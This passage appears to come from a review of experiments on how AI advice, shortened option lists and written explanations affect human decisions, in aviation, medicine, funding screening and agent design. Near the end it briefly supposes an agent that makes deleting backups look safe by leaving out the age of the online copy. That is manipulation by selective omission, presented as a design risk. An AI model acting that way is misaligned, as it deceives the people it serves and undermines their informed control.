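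The extra work of sketching a route didn't protect every pilot. The one who found the poor eastern route chose each next point by its distance from the nearest storm and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said afterwards that west was better. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved. They propose that the computer show the best route in each direction, north and south, so that the pilot has to examine the weather to choose. They warn, though, that pilots may then fixate on the routes shown. They would also let pilots keep building their own routes. On the New Orleans flight, a third of the pilots chose to use about 2% more fuel and fly 3 minutes longer to stay clear of a moving storm, and there was no objective way to say which pilots were right.

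Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith (1997) combined both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and also concluded that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's own work on a problem affects how they assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision. The repeat makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to pilots, although both groups used the same planning program.

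### Doctors who judged before or after the AI

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) tested several arrangements for medical diagnosis. In the two studies that compared the orders directly, diagnoses were more accurate with the AI first, although the pilots' experience seems to favor letting people decide first. With the AI first, doctors saw its answer together with the case. With the doctor first, they recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and gave a final one. In the arrangement in the last column below, neither of two doctors ever sees the AI's answer. Percentages are shares of correct diagnoses.

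| Study | Participants | Cases | Doctor alone | AI alone | AI first | Doctor first | Second doctor breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 14 radiologists | 240 | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Electrocardiograms | 44 medical professionals | 20 | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| Spine X-rays | 16 orthopaedists | 18 | 79% | 78% | not tested | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy videos | 256 specialists and trainees | up to 90 | 77% | 82% | not tested | 80% | 85% |

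Doctors did better when they saw the AI's answer first than when they decided first, by 7 percentage points for the MRI scans and 16 for the electrocardiograms. In both studies they also did better than the AI alone, a result called complementarity, so they were not simply copying its answers. The radiologists who decided first gained only one percentage point from the advice they then received, presumably because they seldom changed their minds.

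The MRI comparison is better controlled because each radiologist read half the scans in each order. The electrocardiogram study used two separate groups, and only the doctor-first group recorded unaided answers. Part of the 16-point gap could therefore reflect a difference in skill between the groups.

These results are compatible with those of the pilots. The simulated AI was right on 80% of the MRI scans and 70% of the electrocardiograms, so an order that gave it more influence would usually help. On the San Antonio flight, the computer was wrong by design, and more influence did harm. Showing the AI's answer first can therefore raise average accuracy even when rare, dangerous errors are a reason to let the person think first. A designer who cares mainly about those errors should test cases in which the AI is wrong and report those results separately.

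### Keeping the two judgements apart

The arrangement in the last column, which Cabitza and colleagues call *displacement*, avoids the question of who proposes first. One doctor makes a diagnosis without seeing the AI's answer, and software compares the two. If they agree, the diagnosis stands; if not, a second doctor who has seen neither answer decides.

Let *h* be the share of cases that a doctor diagnoses correctly alone, and *m* the share that the AI does. If all the judgements are independent, the final diagnosis is correct with probability

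*hm* + (1 − *h*)*mh* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h*.

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. In the second term, the first doctor is wrong and the second doctor sides with the AI. In the third, the AI is wrong and the second doctor sides with the first. For the MRI scans, *h* = 0.76 and *m* = 0.80 give terms of roughly 0.61, 0.15 and 0.12, which add up to about 87% before rounding, matching the table. For the electrocardiograms, *h* is only 0.54, so the second doctor breaks ties hardly better than chance, and the method does worse than the AI alone.

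Nobody in the four studies worked this way. Cabitza and colleagues simulated the arrangement by randomly pairing the answers that doctors had given before seeing any advice. Their margins of error shrink as they run more simulations, even though the doctors and cases stay the same, so the margins understate how much the result might change with other doctors. The comparison with the AI is also uncertain for the endoscopy videos, because the paper gives the AI's accuracy as 80%, 82% and 84% in different places.

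In a larger reanalysis, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scheme to ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. It compared the scheme with the usual arrangement, in which a person receives the AI's advice and then decides. The separated judgements were more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Weak performers gained 8 points over the usual arrangement and strong ones 1.9.

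The gain comes from how people handle disagreement. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and in about 13 it disagreed and was wrong. People who saw the advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, so they corrected about 7 errors and added about 3. A second person who did not know about the advice agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. That corrects about 15 errors and adds about 7. The net gain over a person working alone is roughly 8 cases in 100 with the second person, compared with 4 when people see the advice.

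These advisees trusted the machine too little, the opposite of the four pilots' problem. But separation is less safe when the AI is wrong. In those cases, the scheme was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because a second person often makes the same mistake as the AI on a hard case. When the AI was right, as it was 77% of the time, the scheme was about 10 points more accurate. On these averages, the scheme loses its overall advantage if mistakes on cases the AI gets wrong are about three times as serious as mistakes on cases it gets right. Whether they are depends on the task, and will differ between assessing a book review and assessing a tumour.

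The scheme also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest having scarce experts decide only the cases on which a junior colleague and the AI disagree. For agents, the bigger difficulty is that all these tasks have a fixed set of answers, usually two. Software can easily check whether two people both called a scan abnormal, but two plans for the same software project will almost never match. The scheme could work for a narrow check within an agent's task, such as whether a message contains confidential data, but is unlikely to work for a whole plan.

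### An agent that calls on people

In the experiments so far, a person decided the case or broke the tie. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the other reversed design, in which the agent runs the task and asks people for input. They were responding to a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people with AI tends to worsen results where the AI alone does better than the people. Tang and colleagues argue that this happens because people in such teams still have to organise the work, which the AI could do more reliably. The paper is called *Human Tool* because the agent calls on a person much as agents call on software tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface.

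Before the session, each participant fills in a questionnaire about what they are good at, what they know and prefer, and which decisions need their approval. The agent receives the answers as a profile. It then divides the task into smaller and smaller steps and decides at each one whether to act alone or ask. It asks in three situations:

- the step needs something people do better, such as creative judgement or action in the physical world;
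- the step depends on information only the person has, such as a private constraint or a preference;
- the step requires someone to take responsibility or give permission.

In travel planning, for instance, the agent builds an itinerary within a budget until there are several valid ways to continue, such as a cheaper trip or a more comfortable one. It then asks the participant to choose, adds the answer to the plan and carries on. The agent asked mostly about such choices and seldom asked participants to confirm something trivial. This avoids the constant interruptions of permission prompts.

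Thirty-two people aged 21 to 35 took part, 16 in travel planning and 16 in writing a story outline. Everyone did one 15-minute task with Human Tool and a comparable one with an ordinary assistant, in balanced order. Both systems used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the same interface and software tools. With the ordinary assistant, the person divided up the work and asked for help when they wanted it.

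| Measure | Agent leads | Person leads |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plan, accuracy score | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story outline, score from an AI grader | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Story outline, share of comparisons won with human raters | 61% | 37% |
| Mental effort, story outline (lower is better) | 70.6 | 87.9 |
| Usability, travel planning | 70.9 | 58.2 |
| Usability, story outline | 79.8 | 60.2 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Effort also fell in travel planning, but not significantly (*p* = 0.08). This fits poorly with the claim in the paper's introduction that the framework reduces workload where the AI has the advantage. Travel planning was meant to be that kind of task, but the clear reduction came in story writing, where human input was supposed to matter most.

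Tang and colleagues describe the ability to call on the person as the only difference between the two systems, but the system with this ability also had other features, including the personal profile and instructions to guide people step by step, encourage them and use humour. Participants often praised the step-by-step guidance. An assistant that guided people just as well but left them in charge might have produced some of the same gains, but the study did not test one.

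Participants still made choices when the agent led. One liked that the agent asked "at the right time", once it had brought up the options. The agent-led design therefore contains many small decisions in which the agent proposes and the person chooses, but the person loses control over which questions come up. An agent that asks which hotel to book, but never whether the trip should be shorter, has the agenda control described earlier, applied to questions instead of options. Some participants reported feeling "carried along", and Tang and colleagues propose light checkpoints so that people can take back control.

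Because the same people tried both systems, 16 participants per task were enough to detect large differences in quality and satisfaction. But a 15-minute first encounter can't show whether people would still answer carefully after a month of questions, or whether they would lose the habit of planning for themselves. The study also didn't measure time saved, since the runs had a fixed length. It contained no planted errors, and a bad hotel booking would have lowered a score without harming anyone, so the study didn't test how well people stop an agent's mistakes when it leads. Repeating it with a few attractive but impossible flight connections in the agent's itineraries would be a simple way to test this.

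## Experiments in which the AI shortens the list

Tang and colleagues put the agent in charge because people who receive AI advice often do worse than the AI would alone. Another remedy is to have the AI remove the weaker options and let the person choose from the rest.

### How often the pair falls short

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

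| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two alone, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text. The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

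In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, so the result depended on whether people knew when to follow it. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In sorting bird pictures, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was lower than if they had accepted all of its answers.

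More recent AI has not removed the loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 with 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong.

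The update also found better results where the person and the AI did different parts of the job. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea behind shortened lists, where the AI eliminates options and the person chooses among the rest without having to decide whether to trust a recommendation.

### How the software builds the list

Most of this research concerns classification, in which each case has one correct label, such as the animal in a photo. A classifier gives every possible label a probability, and the software then has to decide which labels to show. The list is known as a *prediction set*, and the usual way to build it is *conformal prediction*. It works in four steps:

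1. Researchers set aside some cases with known answers that they did not use to train the classifier.
2. For each of these cases, they take the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label and subtract it from one. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores and pick a threshold. With *n* cases and an allowed error rate of α, it is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the form given by Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*. With 99 cases and 10% allowed error, this is the 90th smallest score.
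4. For a new case, the software scores every label in the same way and shows the person only those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.92, so a label needs a probability of at least 8% to pass. For a blurred photo, the classifier gives 50% to dog, 30% to cat, 12% to bear and very little to anything else, and the person sees three labels. For a sharp photo, it gives 97% to dog, and the person sees only that label. The list is therefore long only when the classifier is unsure.

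If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. It passes the threshold in 90 of those positions, so the list contains the correct label 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its lists will be longer. It no longer holds if the new photos come from a different camera. The 90% rate is also an average over all cases, so a list of diagnoses could contain the right one 90% of the time overall and still omit a rare disease in most of the patients who have it.

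### The best length for a list

If people have to choose from the list, their accuracy is

share of lists that contain the correct label × accuracy when it is there.

Suppose people choose the correct label 70% of the time on their own. The AI then gives them a shorter list that contains the correct label in 95% of cases. This makes the choice easier, and when the list contains the correct label, people choose it 85% of the time, so their overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. The other rows below, whose numbers are also invented, show the effect of longer and shorter lists.

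| List | Contains the correct label | Accuracy when it does | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Long | 99% | 76% | 75% |
| Medium | 95% | 85% | 81% |
| Short | 85% | 92% | 78% |
| One label | 77% | 100% | 77% |

The medium list beats both the person alone (first row) and the AI alone (last row), as lists of intermediate length did in Donahue and colleagues' model. With 95% coverage, it still helps as long as people get at least 74% of the covered cases right. In a real task, though, researchers have to measure how much easier a shorter list makes the choice.

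### Strict lists and lists that people may leave

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested AI-shortened lists with 2,751 people recruited online, who made 194,407 choices. Participants sorted photos distorted with noise into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. People working alone were right 76% of the time and the classifier 85%. The researchers set aside 120 of the 1,200 photos to calibrate the lists, which allowed 120 thresholds for deciding which categories to keep. They collected answers for every list these thresholds could produce, so they could compare the thresholds directly.

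Except on easy photos, people were more accurate with shorter lists, as long as the correct label was still included. This pattern makes it faster to find the best threshold, because one answer provides information about many thresholds. Someone who picks the right label from a list of five would presumably also have picked it from a list of three that includes it, and would certainly have failed with a list that doesn't. The software always tests the middle threshold of those still in question, so it can cover all 120 with about seven answers rather than one for each. It then repeats the process and drops thresholds that are clearly worse than another.

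The study also compared a strict rule, which required people to choose from the list, with a lenient rule, which also let them select "Other" and name any of the remaining categories. People were more accurate under the strict rule at every threshold that gave competitive results, even though the lenient rule let them give the right answer when they saw that it was missing from the list.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by comparing two counts under the lenient rule. People chose a wrong label when the correct one was on the list more often than they chose the correct label when it was missing from the list. Some of those wrong choices were also on the list, and the strict rule would not have prevented them, so the counts don't show exactly how much harm leaving the list did. The difference in accuracy between the two rules doesn't depend on these counts.

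An earlier experiment suggests that people like lists even when the lists don't make them more accurate. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, showed 18 images to 30 people. Half of them saw the AI's single best guess and half saw a list, and neither group had to follow the AI. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but the list group rated their trust in the AI at 8.0 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.9 for the single-guess group, and also found the AI more useful. The researchers chose six of the images because the best guess was wrong but the list contained the right answer, which gave the list group a good chance to do better. With only 15 people per group, though, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

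Babbar and colleagues also found that lists can become too long to use. With 100 possible labels and an AI that was right about 65% of the time, one standard method produced lists of more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images. The researchers got shorter lists by handing some cases to the person without AI advice.

### Action sets and the wildfire game

An agent usually takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) extended the strict list to such tasks. At each step, an AI scores every available action, and the software rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The person must then choose from the *action set*, which contains every action that scores within ε (epsilon) of the best.

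Suppose there are five actions, with scores of 1.00 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.80 for C, 0.40 for D and 0 for E.

| ε | Actions the person may choose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | The AI |
| 0.1 | A, B | Mostly the AI |
| 0.25 | A, B, C | Shared |
| 0.7 | A, B, C, D | Mostly the person |
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | The person |

The two extreme values of ε reproduce the AI alone and the person alone, so the best value does at least as well on average as either. This guarantee makes the design attractive, but it holds only if someone finds that value.

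Testing every value of ε would take too many games. The software therefore adds a small random boost to the scores of all actions except the best, so that an action just outside the limit is sometimes included. As a result, average performance changes gradually with ε, and testing one value also gives information about nearby values. The search first splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75. If one does much worse than the other, the search drops that half. It then splits what remains and tests the new midpoints with more games each, and a smaller gap is now enough to drop an interval. This continues until the budget of games runs out.

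To test the design, Straitouri and colleagues built a game in which players try to save as many tiles as possible from a fire spreading across a forest of 100 tiles. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread to healthy tiles next to those still burning. Denser forest catches fire more easily, and a burning tile left alone burns out after three turns. The AI had learned the game from 150,000 simulated rounds. The software greyed out the burning tiles that were not in the action set. The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, who played ten games each, with different values of ε. The best tenth of players earned double pay.

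At the best value, around 0.1, players with action sets scored 29.65% better than people without the AI and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The score counts the tiles that catch fire. If people alone lost 50 tiles in a game, the AI alone would lose about 36 and players with action sets about 35. So nearly all of the improvement over people alone came from the AI, and the player's choices saved less than one more tile per game.

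The small gain over the AI is statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). It is also notable because the AI was much better than the people, which is the situation in which Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest losses. Picking the best of many values of ε and reporting its result on the same games tends to exaggerate a gain, but several values beat the AI, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The researchers recorded the state of the game, the action and the reward at each step, but not how long players took, so it is unclear whether the gain would justify a person's time. They also didn't record whether players minded the restriction.

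They tested the search method separately, using results from the recorded games. For the same number of games, it came closer to the best ε than a simpler method that spread its tests evenly over the range. One example run was allowed 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played in the whole study. A company probably could not ask its staff to make that many practice decisions before the tool was ready.

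### When the list leaves out the right answer

A strict list can force a mistake. If the list leaves out a rare disease, a doctor who would have recognised it can't diagnose it, however sure they are. A strict list also gives whoever builds it the agenda control described earlier, although in these experiments the AI had the same goal as the person.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) address this objection in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, where they define *counterfactual harm* as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system. Average accuracy hides such cases. In the medium list above, the correct label is missing in 5 of every 100 cases. If people would have got 3 of those right alone, the list causes 3 errors and prevents about 14 others, so accuracy still rises from 70% to 81%.

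*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, with three possible labels whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first label is correct, the person can only guess among all three. When the second or third is correct, the person sometimes picks the first by mistake but never confuses the second with the third.

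| List | First label correct (40%) | Second label correct (35%) | Third label correct (25%) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | Always right | Always wrong | Always wrong | 40% |
| First and second | Right 50% of the time | Right 60% of the time | Always wrong | 41% |
| All three | Right 33% of the time | Right 60% of the time | Right 60% of the time | 49% |
| Second and third | Always wrong | Always right | Always right | 60% |

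The best list leaves out the most likely label. Conformal prediction can't produce this list because it adds labels in order of probability, so its best option here is to show all three. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, and they offer a quicker method that does at least as well as conformal prediction if their model of the person's mistakes is right. But in about 13 of every 100 cases, the omitted label is correct and the person would have picked it from the full list. With the shorter list, the person gets all of those cases wrong but 24 others right. A designer who looked only at accuracy would choose the shorter list without noticing the new errors.

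Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez show how to limit this kind of harm before anyone uses the system. They collect people's unaided answers to cases with known solutions. For each possible threshold, they count the cases in which the person was right but the list would have left out the correct label. They then allow only thresholds for which

(harmed cases + 1) / (all cases + 1)

is no higher than a chosen cap. With 99 cases and a cap of 5%, a threshold may harm at most 4 of them. With a cap of 1%, it may not harm any.

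The experiments used the distorted photos and five different classifiers. Every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% cap on harm. Designers therefore have to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid taking correct answers away from people.

The method assumes that shortening a list never causes a person to miss a correct label that is still on it. Nobody can check this for an individual, because a person who has already judged a photo with one list can't judge it afresh with another. A weaker assumption, which applies only to averages, can be tested, but the method then gives a range for the harm instead of a single figure, and the range is often wide. The method also counts all mistakes as equally bad, so a list that sometimes omits a harmless mole and one that sometimes omits a melanoma could both meet the cap.

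Another response is to let the person propose first. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a design in which the person names a set of plausible answers and the AI then adds or removes some. The AI must keep the correct answer with high probability if the person's set contains it, and add it often enough if the set doesn't. Among the lists that meet both requirements, the AI aims for the shortest. This arrangement protects what the person already knows but requires more work from them. Over several rounds, the protection becomes harder to define because the AI's first list can influence what the person proposes next.

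### From photos and fires to agents

Both large experiments used simple tasks and online workers, and it is hard to guess which way this biases the results. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so professionals might gain more from a list. They might also lose more, because a strict list could exclude more answers that they would have gotten right on their own. Evidence from medicine is encouraging but limited. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez mention a Google tool that offers doctors and nurses a set of possible skin conditions. A study of the tool by Jain and colleagues found better diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

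Action sets need separate options that the AI can score, so they suit a narrow step better than a whole plan, as does the scheme that kept the two judgements apart. They could help an owner choose which of twelve old backups to delete. But an AI that writes three plans and shows the best two has not searched all the possibilities, and a strict list would exclude every plan it did not write. The case for strict lists is therefore much weaker for whole plans, and a user should probably be able to add an option.

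The wildfire system also used the same ε in every situation, whether a poor choice would lose one tile or twenty. On a laptop, a generous list does little harm when the agent is clearing temporary files, but the owner might want a much stricter one when it is deleting backups. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues expect that using different values for different situations could improve performance, but each additional value would need more test games. They also optimised only the average score and say that high-stakes uses would have to account for safety and fairness.

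*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a persistent gap between progress in conformal methods and their practical impact. It argues that the gap exists because people rarely want a prediction for its own sake and care more about how errors affect the decisions that follow. Larger trials with professionals would help close the gap, but they are expensive. Even with online workers, the photo study cost £7,150 and the wildfire study £5,280.

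## Experiments on reasons and risk assessments

In the wildfire game, the software greyed out the weaker choices without explaining why they were weak. An agent built on a language model can give a rationale and a risk assessment for every option to help the person judge them. But a well-written rationale may make people accept a bad option as readily as a good one.

### Screening health innovations

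*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written reasons using real applications to MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds start-ups with a social purpose. More than 2,200 teams applied to its 2024 competition. Staff usually reject about half of the applications before outside judges read the rest.

The researchers randomly picked 48 applications from a health equity challenge and had 228 people screen them. The screeners were 72 experts (Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students or recent graduates. They passed or failed each application on five criteria. Solve treats three as objective: whether the product is at least a prototype, whether it addresses the challenge, and whether it relies on technology. The other two are subjective: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good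 enough to deserve an outside reader's time.

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, judged the same applications after seeing examples of Solve's past decisions. Each screener then worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, a recommendation alone on each criterion, or the same recommendation with a rationale of about 200 words. A timer limited screeners to two and a half minutes per application. The table shows the share of applications that screeners passed.

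| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 76% | 56% | 45% |
| All applications | 68% | 62% | 57% |

GPT-4's recommendation alone changed many decisions. Adding reasons made no detectable difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or objected on objective grounds. When it objected on subjective grounds, where screeners had the fewest facts to check the reasons against, adding them lowered the pass rate by another 11 or 12 percentage points (*p* = 0.006). Experts followed GPT-4's rejections about as much as the students did.

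Reasons led screeners to follow the advice more closely but didn't improve their selections. Outside judges rated the quality of the applications, and in the working paper, screeners who saw only recommendations chose better ones than unaided screeners or those who also saw reasons. A later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both kinds of AI help beat unaided screening. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) says that a 2026 revision again found a benefit only from the bare recommendation. In that revision, reasons also led screeners to reject more applications that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether reasons cancel the benefit of a recommendation or just add nothing to it, but none found that adding reasons improved quality.

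Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks to measure how closely screeners looked. When GPT-4 gave reasons for an objective rejection, the screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. This could mean that looking closely helps screeners spot bad advice, but those who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view. Nobody assigned screeners to click more, so the data can't show whether the clicking or the disagreement came first.

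The AI didn't save time either. Decision times were the same in all three conditions, although the timer left little room for a difference. Co-author Léonard Boussioux said in an interview for the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat* that experts examined the suggestions closely, usually ended up agreeing, and didn't finish any sooner.

### Why people accept reasons without checking them

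Before language models became common, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they see the advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. These designs improved safety by reducing over-reliance, but people were less satisfied with them. Holmberg and colleagues add that someone who answers first still has to interpret the AI's finished conclusion, and is now anchored on their own.

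Effort partly explains why people rely too much on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which people could check an AI's answer either by doing the reading themselves or by studying its summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer. Vasconcelos, one of the researchers interviewed, expects people to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

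Designers can judge a rationale by whether the user can check it quickly. If an agent proposes deleting phone backups and shows the date of the newest online copy with a link to its contents, the owner can check the rationale in seconds. A paragraph on why old backups are usually redundant takes longer to read and gives the owner nothing to check.

University of Pennsylvania researchers found that people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers 73.2% of the time, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. Time pressure increased this, while rewards and immediate feedback reduced it. The owner of a full laptop gets no reward for checking and no quick feedback, since they may not miss a deleted photo for months.

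### Reasons for right and wrong diagnoses

The screening experiment had only judges' ratings, not correct answers. Medical images allow a cleaner test because researchers can separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photos, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, some saw similar photos, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's unaided answers.

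| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kind of AI output that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written reasons gave the best average only because the AI was right in five cases out of six. Compared with the bare answer, they added 4.8 points on each case the AI got right and subtracted 6.5 on each case it got wrong. Over ten right and two wrong cases, that is a gain of 48 points and a loss of 13, so reasons lose their advantage if a mistake on a case the AI gets wrong is about 3.7 times as serious as a mistake on one it gets right. This seems quite possible for a melanoma that the AI calls harmless.

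The wrong explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation correctly described its two halves as mismatched. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. So a person who checks only whether the stated facts are true can still accept a false conclusion. Poor writing did not protect people either. When the AI was right, written reasons had a larger advantage over heat maps and similar photos if dermatologists had rated the explanations as low in quality.

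Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed a wide range of skin conditions from photos. On their own, they were right 11.5% of the time. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the answer with written reasons raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong explanations misled the physicians much less than they had misled lay people. Reasons also made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague.

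Expertise protected these physicians but not the experts who screened health innovations, and the reason is unclear. It may be that a physician can check a claim about a skin lesion against the photo and medical training, while even an expert has no firm standard for whether an application deserves an outside reader. The lay people and physicians in the skin study also did different tasks, so the comparison between them is only rough.

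Both groups did worse on the cases the AI got wrong if they saw its answer before forming their own. This qualifies the finding by Cabitza and colleagues that doctors were more accurate on average when the AI went first. An agent could reasonably show its suggestion first when the clean-up is reversible, but it has more reason to ask the owner what they need to keep before proposing a permanent deletion.

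Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to improve decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. The explanations increased reliance on the AI somewhat at best, and accuracy stayed about the same as when people saw only the AI's predictions. The most persuasive versions may have made decisions worse, though the paper describes this result as preliminary.

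Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) provide the best counterexample in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 difficult cases to 101 radiologists, some without AI and some with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 (could be chance) |
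| Ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the short answer by 7.2 percentage points (*p* = 0.04), and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. But GPT-4 also got one more diagnosis in 20 right when asked to reason step by step. If the radiologists simply followed the advice, that one case would account for 5 of the 7.2 points. The short answers also contained some reasoning, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare reasons with no reasons. It supports asking a model for step-by-step advice, but it is weaker evidence about why such advice works. Lane and colleagues and Xu and colleagues kept the AI's answer the same and changed only what came with it, so their results are better evidence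 on the effect of reasons.

### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes evaluative AI, which presents the evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending any. The design is meant to keep people from reasoning backwards from a conclusion they have been given.

On the laptop, the agent would list all three ways to free space without highlighting one. For the phone backups, it would mention the 90 GB freed and that the online copy is four months old. For the videos, it would mention the 60 GB freed and the risk of losing the external drive. The owner would have to weigh these points, which takes more effort than accepting a suggestion.

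This design still gives the agent considerable power. Holmberg and colleagues point out that the AI normally produces the evidence without the person's involvement. Without recommending deletion, an agent can make it look safe by leaving out the age of the online copy. This is a form of agenda control in which the agent selects the facts the person sees instead of the options.

The list of five diagnoses that GPT-4 gave the radiologists resembles Miller's design, because it included evidence for each diagnosis and often evidence against it. The radiologists gained little from it. But GPT-4 ranked the diagnoses and marked one as the best fit, so the list was still a recommendation, and its top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. The experiment is therefore a poor test of evaluative AI, though it suggests that adding reasons to a longer list is not enough. Length alone can't explain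 the weak result, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers averaged 189.

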